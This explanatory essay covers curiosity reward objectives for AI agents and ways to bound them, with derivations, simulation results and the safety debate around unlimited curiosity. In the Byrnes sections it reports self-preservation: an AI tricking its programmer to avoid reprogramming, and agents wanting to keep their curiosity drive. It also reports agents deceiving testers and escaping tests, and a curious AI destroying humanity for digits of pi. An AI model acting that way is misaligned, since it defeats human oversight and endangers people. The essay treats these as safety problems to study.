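# Bounded, satiable and domain-restricted curiosity objectives for AI agents

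## Why an AI's curiosity might need a limit

A curiosity objective rewards a learning agent for novelty, surprise or learning, regardless of what else its actions achieve. Engineers use such rewards in programs that would otherwise rarely find anything useful, and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model why babies prefer odd toys and rats prefer complicated mazes. Designers usually don't limit how much learning is rewarded or on what subject, so the agent can keep collecting the reward for learning about anything. This hardly matters when a program is exploring a video game, but it might matter a great deal when an agent can plan and act in the real world. That is the reason to consider curiosity objectives that are bounded (the reward stops after a certain amount of learning), satiable (it stops once the agent has found out what it was after) or domain-restricted (it covers only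 one named subject).

### Reward functions and value functions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The designers write the *reward function*, which is the code that computes this number. For a chess program, it might be one line that returns 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

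Since a reward like that arrives only at the end of the game, most agents also learn a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will eventually bring. In a common version, the value Q of taking action a in situation s satisfies

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here the sum runs over the situations s′ that might come next, P is the probability of each, R is the immediate reward, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The agent uses Q to choose its actions. The reward function therefore affects behaviour only through the rewards the agent has learned to expect, which can differ from those the function actually gives.

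The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes builds on this distinction in a series about "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns roughly as a brain does. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume, produces useless outputs at first and learns everything it knows within a lifetime. The genome specifies the Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem and does not learn from scratch. One of its jobs is to send rewards to the Learning Subsystem. In his account, a squirrel and a human have vaguely similar learning machinery, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts.

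Under this plan, a designer would write the Steering Subsystem by hand and train the Learning Subsystem. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, a post that Byrnes last revised in January 2026, describes two requirements. The hand-written rewards must match what the designer wants ("outer alignment"), and the learned value function must match the rewards ("inner alignment"). Curiosity makes outer alignment harder because it rewards something other than what the designer ultimately wants done.

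Curiosity is also an unusual kind of reward because it depends on what the agent already knows. The same page of a book gives a large reward on the first reading and a small one on the tenth. Almost every other reward function in the reinforcement-learning literature depends on things an outsider could check, such as whether a pole stayed balanced. Byrnes suspects that safe brain-like AI will need rewards that depend on the agent's thoughts, but he names curiosity as one that makes safety problems worse.

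### What counts as curiosity

*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) used simulated agents to compare six ways of scoring how much an agent finds out, three of which matter here.

The simplest curiosity reward is for **novelty**, and it uses visit counts to give the agent more reward for going to places it has visited less often. A designer might set the reward for the Nth visit to 1/√N, which gives 1 for the first visit, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth.

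**Prediction error**, or surprise, rewards the agent when something unexpected happens. One can measure surprise in bits as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the agent had given to what it saw. An outcome with probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, and one with probability 1/8 carries three.

**Information gain** rewards a change in the agent's beliefs. To define it one needs entropy, a measure of how uncertain a probability distribution is. If the agent divides its belief among hypotheses h with probabilities p(h), the entropy in bits is

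H = −Σ p(h) · log₂ p(h)

Two equally likely hypotheses give one bit, four give two bits, and certainty gives zero. After an observation o the agent updates p(h) to p(h | o), and the information gain is the distance between the new belief and the old:

IG(o) = Σ p(h | o) · log₂ [p(h | o) / p(h)]

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its average over the observations the agent might make is the uncertainty the agent can expect to remove, which equals the entropy before the observation minus the expected entropy after it.

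For example, suppose an agent knows that a coin is either fair or two-headed and gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, so the entropy of its belief is one bit. On the first toss, it expects tails with probability 1/4. Tails would prove the coin is fair, a gain of one bit. Heads, with probability 3/4, would raise the probability that the coin is two-headed from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of about 0.08 bits. The expected gain from the first toss is therefore 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.31 bits.

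### How an agent can farm noise

Now suppose that the coin comes up tails. The agent knows that it is fair and has nothing left to learn about it, so the information gain from every later toss is zero. Each toss still produces one bit of surprise, though, because heads and tails are equally likely. After a thousand more tosses, an agent rewarded for prediction error has earned a thousand bits of reward without learning anything. Researchers often call this the noisy-TV problem, after the image of an agent that stays in front of a screen full of static.

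The agent here is already predicting as well as possible, but its reward function treats irreducible randomness as ignorance that more experience could reduce.

Gruaz and colleagues saw the effect in simulation. Their agents started with no knowledge of a small artificial world of 100 locations and estimated, for each action, the probability of ending up in each place:

P(s′ | s, a) = (C(s, a, s′) + 1/N) / (C(s, a) + 1)

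C(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in place s, C(s, a, s′) is the number of times this led to s′, and N is the number of places. In an ordinary corridor, where an action always has the same result, surprise falls quickly under this rule. With 100 places, the surprise is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, the first time the agent tries an action, about one bit the second time, and below 0.14 bits after ten repetitions. One class of worlds also contained a room in which actions sent the agent to a random neighbouring place. For a place with four equally likely neighbours, the surprise never falls much below two bits, however long the agent stays.

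Over 2,000 steps in each of 50 such worlds, the surprise-seeking agents tended to linger in the random room after they had learned enough about the rest, so they covered the world unevenly. Agents that sought novelty or information gain were less sensitive to the randomness. An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best performance on all of the study's measures and also helped agents collect external rewards.

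Information gain is therefore a better curiosity reward than prediction error, at least for an agent that can consider the hypothesis that a coin is random. Its total can also be bounded, unlike that of prediction error. But even though it measures learning correctly, it still rewards learning, and the safety concern is about an agent that cares too much about it.

### Byrnes's case for and against the drive

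Byrnes thinks that leaving curiosity out would probably not work. A brain-like agent at the start of training knows nothing about the world or itself, so it can't work out that exploring would be useful. Something has to push it towards new experience, and a built-in curiosity drive is the obvious candidate. His evidence is that curiosity rewards seem essential to good performance in parts of machine learning, and that humans appear to have such a drive. He also expects that the agent would need a push towards particular things, such as human speech. His argument concerns agents that learn from scratch. He thinks today's large language models get most of their abilities from imitating human text, and he warns against drawing conclusions about one kind of system from the other.

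The same drive is dangerous later on, because an agent that has come to value satisfying its own curiosity may do so at the expense of things people care about much more. Byrnes gives the example of an agent fascinated by patterns in the digits of π. If it is curious enough, it might want to wipe out humanity and cover the Earth with supercomputers that compute more digits.

π suits the purpose because it never runs out. To an agent that cannot guess the next digit, each one carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of surprise, and the billionth digit carries as much as the first. More computers mean more digits per second, and there is no point at which the agent has enough of them.

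The agent in this story harms people without bearing them any ill will, through what the AI safety literature calls instrumental convergence. An agent that can plan and cares about the state of the future will find certain things useful for almost any goal, including staying switched on, keeping its present goals, and acquiring money and influence. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open her laptop to reprogram it. Being reprogrammed would make a cure less likely, so the AI rates a plan to trick her above a plan to do nothing. The same reasoning applies to an AI that wants to compute digits.

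This thought experiment assumes that the agent values discovery for its own sake, plans far ahead, and values nothing else enough to outweigh the digits. Plenty of people are intensely curious but would not go to such lengths, presumably because they want other things too. Byrnes himself thinks that a brain-like AI could have a mixture of motives, as humans do, and that not all of these need lead to power-seeking. The weaker claim, that a drive installed as an end in itself will compete with other ends and sometimes win, seems hard to deny. In experiments cited by Gruaz and colleagues, curiosity led adults to risk an electric shock just to learn the secret of a magic trick, and led monkeys to give up juice for information about future rewards.

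### Switching it off

Byrnes proposes turning off the curiosity reward once the agent has learned enough to seek information without it. An agent that already knows a lot about the world and is trying to invent a better solar cell will still look for new information and run surprising experiments, because it has learned that this is how to get better solar cells. Byrnes argues that removing the reward at this stage should eventually make the agent more capable, presumably because it would stop pursuing irrelevant puzzles. For this reason, he considers curiosity a less severe problem than other parts of alignment, for which nobody has any plan.

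Byrnes worries about when programmers should switch the curiosity drive off. If they do it too early, the agent may never become competent. If they wait too long, they may have a capable agent that values its curiosity and wants to keep it. Nobody knows the right time. The usual way to find it would be to train many agents with different switch-off times and see which does best, but that means deliberately leaving the drive on too long in some of them. Byrnes asks how anyone could do this safely when those agents might be trying to deceive their testers and escape from the test, and he admits that he has no great answer.

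The ordinary engineering cycle does not help much either. A developer trains an agent, dislikes what it does, turns it off, edits the reward and tries again. Byrnes expects this to work well for a long time and then fail abruptly, when agents become good enough at planning to plan around the developer's intervention.

A limit inside the reward function would have some of the same benefits as switching curiosity off, without requiring anyone to choose when to do it. If the curiosity reward ends by itself, because it reaches a ceiling or the question gets answered, there is less left to switch off and perhaps less for the agent to defend. But the limit has the same problem as the switch. Both act on the reward function, while the agent acts on its learned value function, and many different value functions are compatible with the same history of rewards.

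### The claim that unlimited curiosity is safe

Elon Musk has argued for nearly the opposite of a limit on curiosity since he launched his AI company, xAI, in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported his theory that a "maximally curious, maximally truthful" AI is probably the safest kind, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He said that people are probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system put together. He also preferred this approach to programming morality into a machine, which would raise the question of whose morality to use.

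Musk still held the view in February 2026, when he told the podcasters Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison that xAI's mission is to understand the universe. He argued that an AI has to be curious and has to exist to do that, so it will want intelligence to spread and last. He also argued that an AI that is curious about everything will want to see where humanity goes, because a future with people in it is more interesting than a future with a bunch of rocks. He said curiosity was the best goal he could think of for such a mind, but he told Patel that he was describing probabilities, not guarantees, and that he does not expect humans to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are.

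Unlike an agent that wants only to make money or solar cells, an agent that wants to learn has a reason not to destroy a complicated thing before studying it.

The main objection is that an AI's interest in humans would not protect them. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Scott Alexander notes that many researchers are keenly interested in fruit flies, but the flies seldom fare well. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing, or it might want to study both, with half of humanity as a control group. It might learn more efficiently by dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest. Even if it started by studying happy people, it would eventually learn all it could from them. Alexander points out that researchers have occasionally built colonies of contented rats, then returned to other experiments once they had seen what happened.

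Another objection is that Musk compares humanity with rocks, whereas an agent that maximises something would choose the best option available. In the interview, Patel granted that people may be more interesting than Mars but asked whether they are more interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that getting rid of humanity would yield only a minuscule number of extra robots, all identical, and would lose everything one could have learned from watching people. This counts against making more copies of the same robot but, as Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, not against making different ones. He added that if the aim is to understand the universe, the easiest way to know where humanity will go is to make the answer "nowhere".

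The formal definitions of curiosity support the critics, since none of the three rewards gives priority to people. A reward based on prediction error is higher for static than for conversation. Information gain falls to zero for any subject the agent has nothing left to learn about, and a reward based on visit counts is higher for an unvisited crater than for a familiar city. Alexander suspected more generally that most formal definitions of curiosity would give an extremely high score to something people would find very boring.

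He also doubts that anyone could install the intended kind of curiosity, because training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals produce it. When Patel asked about xAI's technical approach to AIs that cheat their reward, Musk talked mostly about better tools for looking inside the model and tracing where its thinking went wrong. Such tools would help with any goal, so they do not make curiosity safer than other goals.

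Musk's argument that a curious AI would preserve humanity depends on the AI never losing interest in people. An agent with limited curiosity will lose interest by design, and its curiosity will then give it no reason to keep people around. A limit can weaken a motive for doing harm, but concern for people would have to come from some other part of the agent.

### Limits of amount, subject and duration

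Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, and he notes that its owner could order it to be maximally curious and later tell it to stop. Like Byrnes's switch, this limit comes from outside the agent, and it depends on the agent still obeying when told to stop. Designers could instead write the limit into the curiosity reward itself, and the agent with the passion for π shows how the possible designs differ.

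One way to limit an agent's curiosity is to cap the amount of learning it is rewarded for, for example by giving it curiosity reward for its first hundred bits of learning and none after that. Those bits could be about π or anything else, but once the agent reaches the cap, another supercomputer would bring it no further curiosity reward.

Designers can limit an agent's curiosity by subject, rewarding it only for learning about a chosen domain, such as the chemistry of solar cells, or a single unknown, such as which of four materials conducts best. Learning digits of π then earns no reward from the start. Within the permitted subject, however, the agent may be as curious as before, and a field like chemistry leaves it a great deal to learn.

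A limit on duration ends the reward once the agent has its answer. An agent rewarded for finding the thousandth digit of π would receive no further reward after finding it, provided that some test could determine when the question was answered. That test needs a threshold for how certain the agent must be, and an agent that can always check its answer again may never reach that threshold.

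## The ceiling on total information gain

Total information gain, unlike total prediction error, has a built-in limit. The total gain an agent can expect over its lifetime cannot exceed the entropy of its initial beliefs. An agent that starts with four bits of uncertainty can expect to gain at most four bits, whatever it does and however long it runs.

### From one observation to a lifetime

Write H₀ for the entropy of the agent's belief before any observation, H₁ for the entropy after one observation, and so on. Before the agent looks, it can work out the gain it should expect by weighting the gain from each possible observation o by its probability p(o):

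E[IG] = Σₒ p(o) Σₕ p(h | o) · log₂ [p(h | o) / p(h)]

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the expression splits in two:

E[IG] = Σₒ p(o) Σₕ p(h | o) · log₂ p(h | o) − Σₕ [Σₒ p(o) · p(h | o)] · log₂ p(h)

The first part is minus the entropy the agent expects to have afterwards. In the second part, the sum in square brackets equals p(h), because a consistent agent's future beliefs average out to its present ones. (If it expected the evidence to favour a hypothesis, it would already believe that hypothesis more.) The second part, with its minus sign, is therefore the present entropy, and

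E[IG] = H₀ − E[H₁]

The same holds for each later observation. Over n observations the expected gains add up to

(H₀ − E[H₁]) + (E[H₁] − E[H₂]) + … + (E[Hₙ₋₁] − E[Hₙ]) = H₀ − E[Hₙ]

Every entropy between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so this telescoping sum reduces to the first entropy minus the last. Entropy is never negative for a list of separate hypotheses, so the total is at most H₀. This holds however the agent chooses its actions, so an agent that plans every experiment for maximum information has the same ceiling as one that acts at random.

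For example, suppose a ball is in one of 16 boxes, all equally likely, so that H₀ = log₂ 16 = 4 bits. An agent that may ask yes-or-no questions can halve the candidates each time and gain one bit from each of four answers. An agent that has to open the boxes one by one learns more slowly. The first box is empty with probability 15/16, which yields only log₂ (16/15), or about 0.09 bits, and holds the ball with probability 1/16, which yields all four bits, so the expected gain is about 0.34 bits. If the ball is in the ninth box opened, the eight empty boxes together yield one bit by cutting the candidates from 16 to eight, and the ninth yields the other three, after which there is nothing left to gain.

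### Why the ceiling holds only on average

In the box example, the gains total exactly four bits wherever the ball is, because no observation misleads the agent. Suppose instead that the agent can't open the boxes but has a detector that indicates the right box three times out of four and otherwise indicates one of the other 15 at random. The ball is in box 9, but the detector first indicates box 3 and then indicates box 9 twice.

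| Reading | Belief in box 9 | Entropy left (bits) | Fall in entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.06 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Box 3 | 0.02 | 1.79 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Box 9 | 0.43 | 1.95 | −0.16 | 1.58 |
| Box 9 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 1.71 | 1.01 |

The gains add up to about 4.8 bits, more than the agent's whole initial uncertainty, although it is still not quite certain where the ball is. It earned 2.2 bits for coming to believe something false and more for changing its mind. Three correct readings would have earned it only about 2.6 bits in total. The average total over all possible sequences of readings stays below four bits.

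In *Planning to Be Surprised*, Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) describe information gain as additive only in expectation. They drew 1,000 samples from a distribution over three outcomes and had a learner estimate the probabilities. The sum of the learner's one-step gains climbed steadily, but the distance between its current and original beliefs rose and fell because some observations pulled the belief back towards its starting point. The two quantities ended far apart.

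A designer can avoid the problem by rewarding the fall in entropy instead. The two rewards have the same average, but the fall in entropy telescopes on every history, so its total never exceeds H₀. However, this reward is sometimes negative. The second reading in the table moved the agent toward the right answer but left it slightly less certain, so the agent would lose 0.16 bits of reward.

The average in the derivation also uses the agent's own probabilities, which may be a poor guide to the real world. To see how far off they can be, suppose the true hypothesis had probability w at the start. The agent's overall expectation is a weighted average of what it would expect under each hypothesis, and the true one contributes with weight w. Since information gain is never negative, w times the true average cannot exceed H₀, so the true average is at most H₀/w. With 16 equally likely hypotheses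 that makes 4 × 16 = 64 bits in the worst case. (In the detector example all the boxes are alike, so there the true average is below four bits too.)

### Agents with no goal but knowledge

Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter studied knowledge-seeking agents, whose only goal is to learn. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) surveys these agents alongside AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI assigns a probability to every computable world and plans to maximise reward. A knowledge-seeking agent assigns probabilities and plans in the same way, but maximises how much it learns instead of reward.

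Orseau's first versions, from 2011, seek observations that they had given a low probability. One of them values an observation at −log₂ of that probability, which is the surprise defined earlier. In a world without randomness, this surprise equals the information gain, because each hypothesis predicts exactly one outcome. An observation with probability 1/8 rules out hypotheses holding 7/8 of the agent's belief, so the surprise and the information gain are both log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

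Once the world contains noise, the two quantities separate:

expected surprise = expected information gain + expected noise

Here the noise is the entropy that would remain in the observation even if the agent knew the true hypothesis. In the earlier example of a coin that is either fair or two-headed, tails has probability 1/4 on the first toss, so the expected surprise is 0.81 bits. Of this, 0.31 bits are the expected information gain worked out earlier. The other 0.5 bits are noise, because the coin is fair with probability 1/2 and a fair coin produces one bit of noise per toss. The ceiling applies only to the information gain, so an entropy-seeking agent would keep tossing the coin for the noise.

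The 2013 version by Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter maximises information gain, so it assigns no value to further flips of the coin once it has identified the coin's type. When it is certain about everything, it values all actions equally.

Even with a finite total to gain, such an agent would accept any harm to others for the last thousandth of a bit, because it has no other goal to weigh against learning. The ceiling restrains an agent only if its objective also includes something that competes with learning.

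### Exploring in proportion to what there is to learn

In practice, designers usually want an agent that mainly does its job but also explores. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes such an agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. Most of the time, Inq takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. Occasionally it explores instead, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn.

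Inq explores by means of expeditions, which are plans for the next m steps chosen to bring the most information. At each step it follows a given expedition of length m with probability

ρ = min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η · V}

where V is the information the agent expected from that expedition when it began and η is a constant set by the designer. With η = 1, the value Cohen and colleagues used in their experiments, a one-step expedition worth 0.2 units of information has a probability of 0.2, and one worth 0.001 has a probability of 0.001. The first term in the brackets keeps all the probabilities together from exceeding 1. Inq doesn't commit to an expedition in advance. To finish one of length five it has to choose to go on five separate times, because an agent that kept getting locked into long expeditions would keep losing reward.

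Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 in any computable world, Inq's performance approaches the best possible from its current situation, as long as it doesn't plan further and further ahead over time. Nobody had known whether any agent could do this. The proof relies on the ceiling. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, the expected gain from every expedition shrinks to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. By then the agent has also learned enough to pick the right actions, since otherwise some expedition would still be informative.

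Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, use the same idea in an agent that explores by asking for help. BoMAI (for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) runs in a sealed room and cares only about the reward in the current episode, which ends before anyone can open the door. In some episodes it maximises that reward itself. In the others a human mentor chooses every action. The agent is uncertain both about how the world works and about how the mentor behaves, and IG is the information it expects about the two together from an episode under the mentor. It hands over control with probability

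p = min{1, η · IG}

Their Limited Exploration Theorem is that the squares of these probabilities, summed over an infinite number of episodes, have a finite expected total:

E[Σ p²] ≤ η · H₀ / (w(mentor) · w(world))

H₀ is the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about the mentor's policy and the world. The two w's are the probabilities the agent initially assigned to the actual policy and the actual world. The proof has four steps.

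1. By definition p is at most η · IG, so IG is at least p/η.
2. The mentor takes over with probability p, so the episode brings an expected gain of at least p · IG, which is at least p²/η.
3. By the agent's own probabilities, the expected gains from all episodes add up to at most H₀. The expected sum of p² is therefore at most η · H₀.
4. That average covers every combination of mentor and world the agent considers possible. The true combination contributes with weight w(mentor) · w(world), and no term is negative, so dividing by this weight gives a bound on what will really happen.

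Suppose the agent considers 16 equally likely worlds and four equally likely mentor policies, so that H₀ = 6 bits, and that η is 0.1 per bit. The bound is then 0.1 × 6 × 4 × 16 = 38.4. Each episode with p of at least 1/2 adds at least 0.25 to the sum, so the expected number of such episodes over the agent's lifetime is less than 154. For episodes with p of at least 1/10, the limit is 3,840.

The theorem doesn't imply that exploration ever stops. If the exploration probability p were 1/i in episode i, the squares would add up to about 1.6, but the probabilities would add up to infinity. The agent would then call on its mentor infinitely often, at ever longer intervals.

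Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent with Inq's guarantee will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. They assume that the real world offers no way to get nearly perfect reward forever. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. If the agent gave something up for good after a hundred attempts, there would be a computable world in which the next attempt would have brought perfect reward ever after. An agent guaranteed to do well in every computable world therefore has to keep trying everything, including things it may not survive. Its total information gain still stays under the ceiling because each failure makes the next one less informative.

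The ceiling limits how much an agent learns, but not how much damage a single experiment can do. Cohen and colleagues again propose a mentor as the remedy. Their agent Mentee works like BoMAI but without separate episodes, and it too asks for help with a probability that falls to zero. They tested it in grids of 100 cells, where an agent that fell into a hidden trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Inq and two other agents explored until they fell in. Mentee left about 7% of its steps to the mentor and outperformed both the mentor and the other three agents. Cohen and colleagues claim only that its exploration is safe, because it could still walk into a trap while pursuing reward on its own.

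### A bonus that leaves the best policy alone

Inq and BoMAI use information gain to decide when to explore. The more common design adds information gain to the task reward as a bonus, so the agent may sacrifice the task for the bonus. The telescoping sum suggests a way to avoid this.

In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved a result about bonuses in ordinary reinforcement learning. A designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be how close a robot is to its goal. Moving from s to s′ then earns the bonus

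F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. A bonus of this form never changes which policy is best. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend the result to potentials that depend on what the agent knows. They treat learning itself as a decision problem (a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP) in which the agent's situation includes everything it has observed so far. Its potential can then be minus the entropy of its beliefs, which rises towards zero as the agent learns.

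With Φ = −H, the bonus at step t is Hₜ − γ · Hₜ₊₁. Adding up the bonuses over a lifetime, each discounted by γᵗ, gives

(H₀ − γH₁) + γ(H₁ − γH₂) + γ²(H₂ − γH₃) + … = H₀

as long as γ is below 1 and the entropy stays bounded. The total is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot favour one policy over another.

Oddly, an agent that never looks for the ball in the 16 boxes gets the same discounted total bonus as one that finds it on the first step. Let γ = 0.9. The agent that finds the ball gets 4 − 0.9 × 0 = 4 on that step and nothing afterwards. The agent that never looks gets 4 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.4 on every step, forever, for a discounted total of 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4.

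Plain information gain, discounted in the usual way, pays the first agent 4 and the second agent 0. Suppose each has one chance either to earn a task reward of 3 or to run an experiment that locates the ball, and knowing where the ball is will never be of any use. With plain information gain the experiment is worth 4 and the task 3, so the best policy is to neglect the task. With the potential-based bonus the task is worth 3 + 4 = 7 and the experiment 0 + 4 = 4. In general

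Hₜ − Hₜ₊₁ = (Hₜ − γ · Hₜ₊₁) − (1 − γ) · Hₜ₊₁

so paying for plain information gain amounts to paying the harmless bonus and then charging the agent, at every step, a tax of (1 − γ) times its remaining uncertainty. An agent will give up task reward to escape the tax. As γ approaches 1 the tax per step approaches zero, and Lidayan and colleagues accordingly describe plain information gain as a potential-based bonus for γ = 1.

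It has also been proved that if a bonus is not potential-based, there is some problem in which it makes the wrong way of learning look best. The potential-based form is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that covers every problem.

One of the guarantee's two gaps concerns agents with a fixed lifetime. If the sum stops after T steps, it comes to H₀ − γᵀ · H_T, so agents still gain by finishing with little uncertainty. For four bits, γ = 0.99 and 50 steps, the most an agent can gain this way is about 2.4. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method by Grant Forbes and colleagues that turns any curiosity reward into potential-based form. The potential is the future curiosity reward the agent expects under its current policy. At the end of each episode, the method cancels all the bonuses given during it. Lidayan and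 colleagues consider this inappropriate for curiosity, because what an agent has learned doesn't lose all its value when an episode ends.

The other gap is that the theorem covers only ideal learners, which work out in advance what each observation would teach them. Most reinforcement learning programs just look for the policy with the highest score. For these, Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker result: if the potential is bounded and never falls during training, the policy that scores best with the bonus eventually comes arbitrarily close to the best policy without it. The budget is again finite, so a potential that never falls must eventually stop rising by any noticeable amount. They list information gain among the rewards of this type, but its potential, minus the entropy, can fall, as it did at the second reading of the detector. A designer could instead use minus the lowest entropy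 reached so far, which never falls.

In one experiment, a program faced 100 levers, one of which gave 10 points per pull. Its bonus was based on a potential of this kind, the number of different levers it had tried, which could never exceed 100. The program tried more levers than it did without a bonus and then settled on the one that gave points. With a different bonus, which rewarded variety in the last ten pulls and never ran out, the program kept leaving the right lever to pull others. In a second experiment, a program had to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. When it received a bonus for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the exit so that it could keep collecting the bonus. With a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far, it learned to get out, and did so sooner than without any bonus.

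A potential-based bonus changes nothing for an ideal learner, so it can't make such an agent more curious than the task justifies. This also limits its usefulness, because it helps only learners that don't see the value of exploring on their own. Byrnes has such learners in mind when he argues that a brain-like agent needs a curiosity drive at the start.

### Where the ceiling gives no practical limit

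All these results depend on H₀, which may be infinite. Cohen and colleagues had to adjust Inq's initial beliefs to avoid this. The usual choice gives each computable world a probability proportional to 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. There are so many complicated worlds that the entropy of this distribution is infinite. Inq instead uses the exponent −K(1 + ε), with ε slightly above zero, which makes complicated worlds a little less probable and the entropy finite.

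Something as simple as a bent coin can also lead to infinite entropy. If its chance of heads could be any number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many hypotheses, and Sun and colleagues note that the expected total gain from T tosses grows with the logarithm of T, without limit. But each doubling of the number of tosses adds only about half a bit, and the nth toss adds roughly 0.7/n bits. A small penalty per toss is therefore enough to make the agent stop, even though the total gain has no ceiling. If the penalty equals the value of a thousandth of a bit, the agent will stop after about 700 tosses.

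A cost helps less when the environment keeps producing new unknowns that are as informative as the old ones. If an agent treats each digit of π as a separate unknown, every digit adds another 3.3 bits to H₀. Sun and colleagues construct a more extreme case, an endless series of gambling machines with more and more possible outcomes. New machines become available so fast that the available information gain grows faster than any discount factor can offset. They conclude that the information in the environment, or at least its growth rate, must be bounded.

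A ceiling can also be finite but too high to matter. An agent with a billion independent yes-or-no questions about the world starts with a billion bits of uncertainty. Even at one bit per second, it would need more than 30 years to resolve it all, and Byrnes worries about what a capable agent might do long before then. The bounds that refer to the real world are much looser, because they divide by the probability the agent first gave to the truth. If the shortest program for the true world is 1,000 bits long, Inq's initial probability for it is roughly 1 in 10³⁰⁰, so the bound on its exploration is extremely large.

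If the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses, dividing by its probability is meaningless and the ceiling can fail completely. Suppose the agent is sure that a coin comes up heads either 3/4 or 1/4 of the time and gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, so its entropy is one bit, but the coin is actually fair. Each head triples the odds in favour of the first hypothesis and each tail divides them by three, so the agent returns to its original beliefs whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal. With a fair coin that happens infinitely often, and each time the next toss brings a gain of 0.19 bits. The agent therefore keeps collecting information gain from pure noise, much as a surprise-seeking agent would.

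In a changing world, the ceiling depends on what counts as a hypothesis. Suppose someone moves the ball to a random box every night. If the agent's hypotheses include where the ball is, it can gain four new bits each day, or 1,460 a year, for as long as the game goes on. If they include only the rule by which the ball moves, the agent has nothing more to gain once it knows the rule, and the ball's position is noise. The ceiling is then low, but the agent gets no curiosity reward for finding the ball. Designers who want an agent to keep up with current events have to include the current state of the world in its hypotheses, or use a similar arrangement, and accept that the agent will always have more to gain.

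The derivation also requires the list of hypotheses to be complete from the beginning. Suppose an agent has found the ball and is certain where it is, so its entropy is zero. It then thinks of 16 other explanations for what it saw and divides half of its belief equally among them. Its entropy rises to three bits, although it has observed nothing new. The terms in the telescoping sum no longer cancel, and the ceiling rises by three bits. The ceiling will rise again each time new concepts give the agent new hypotheses. Inq avoids this by considering every computable world from the start, which is one reason no computer could run it.

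## Capping the curiosity reward

An agent's initial uncertainty limits its curiosity reward, but this limit may be too high to matter. Designers can set a lower one by writing a maximum into the reward function. If the maximum is 100 bits in total, the agent can't get more than that, whatever it believed at the start and however often it revises its ideas.

### Lifetime caps, smooth curves and clips

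Let g be the information an agent gains in one step, G the total it has gained so far, and C the cap. The simplest design pays

total reward = min(G, C)

over the agent's lifetime, so each step earns whatever it adds to min(G, C). With C = 100, an agent that goes from 98 bits to 103 earns 2 for that step and nothing afterwards. The agent with the passion for π gains about 3.3 bits per digit, so it would reach the cap at the 31st digit.

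Since the reward now depends on G, the agent must be able to observe G. Otherwise the same kind of discovery would bring a reward one week and none the next, and the agent couldn't detect why.

A designer who dislikes the sudden stop could use a curve that flattens out:

total reward = C · (1 − e^(−G/C))

With C = 100, the reward for the next bit is about 1 at the start, 0.37 after 100 bits and 0.007 after 500. The total never quite reaches 100, so an agent with nothing else to do would keep learning to gain a little more. The reward is therefore bounded but not satiable. If each bit learned carries a penalty of 0.01, the agent will stop after about 460 bits.

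Engineers often clip rewards at each step to keep training stable, for example by paying min(g, 1). This looks like a cap, but the allowance renews itself at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the most the agent can still look forward to is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

and this is as true after a million steps as it was before the first. The agent never gets any closer to having had enough.

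| Design | Formula | Most it can still earn after 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime cap | min(G, 100) in total | 0 |
| Smooth curve | 100 · (1 − e^(−G/100)) in total | 0.0045 |
| Per-step clip | min(g, 1) at each step | 100 |

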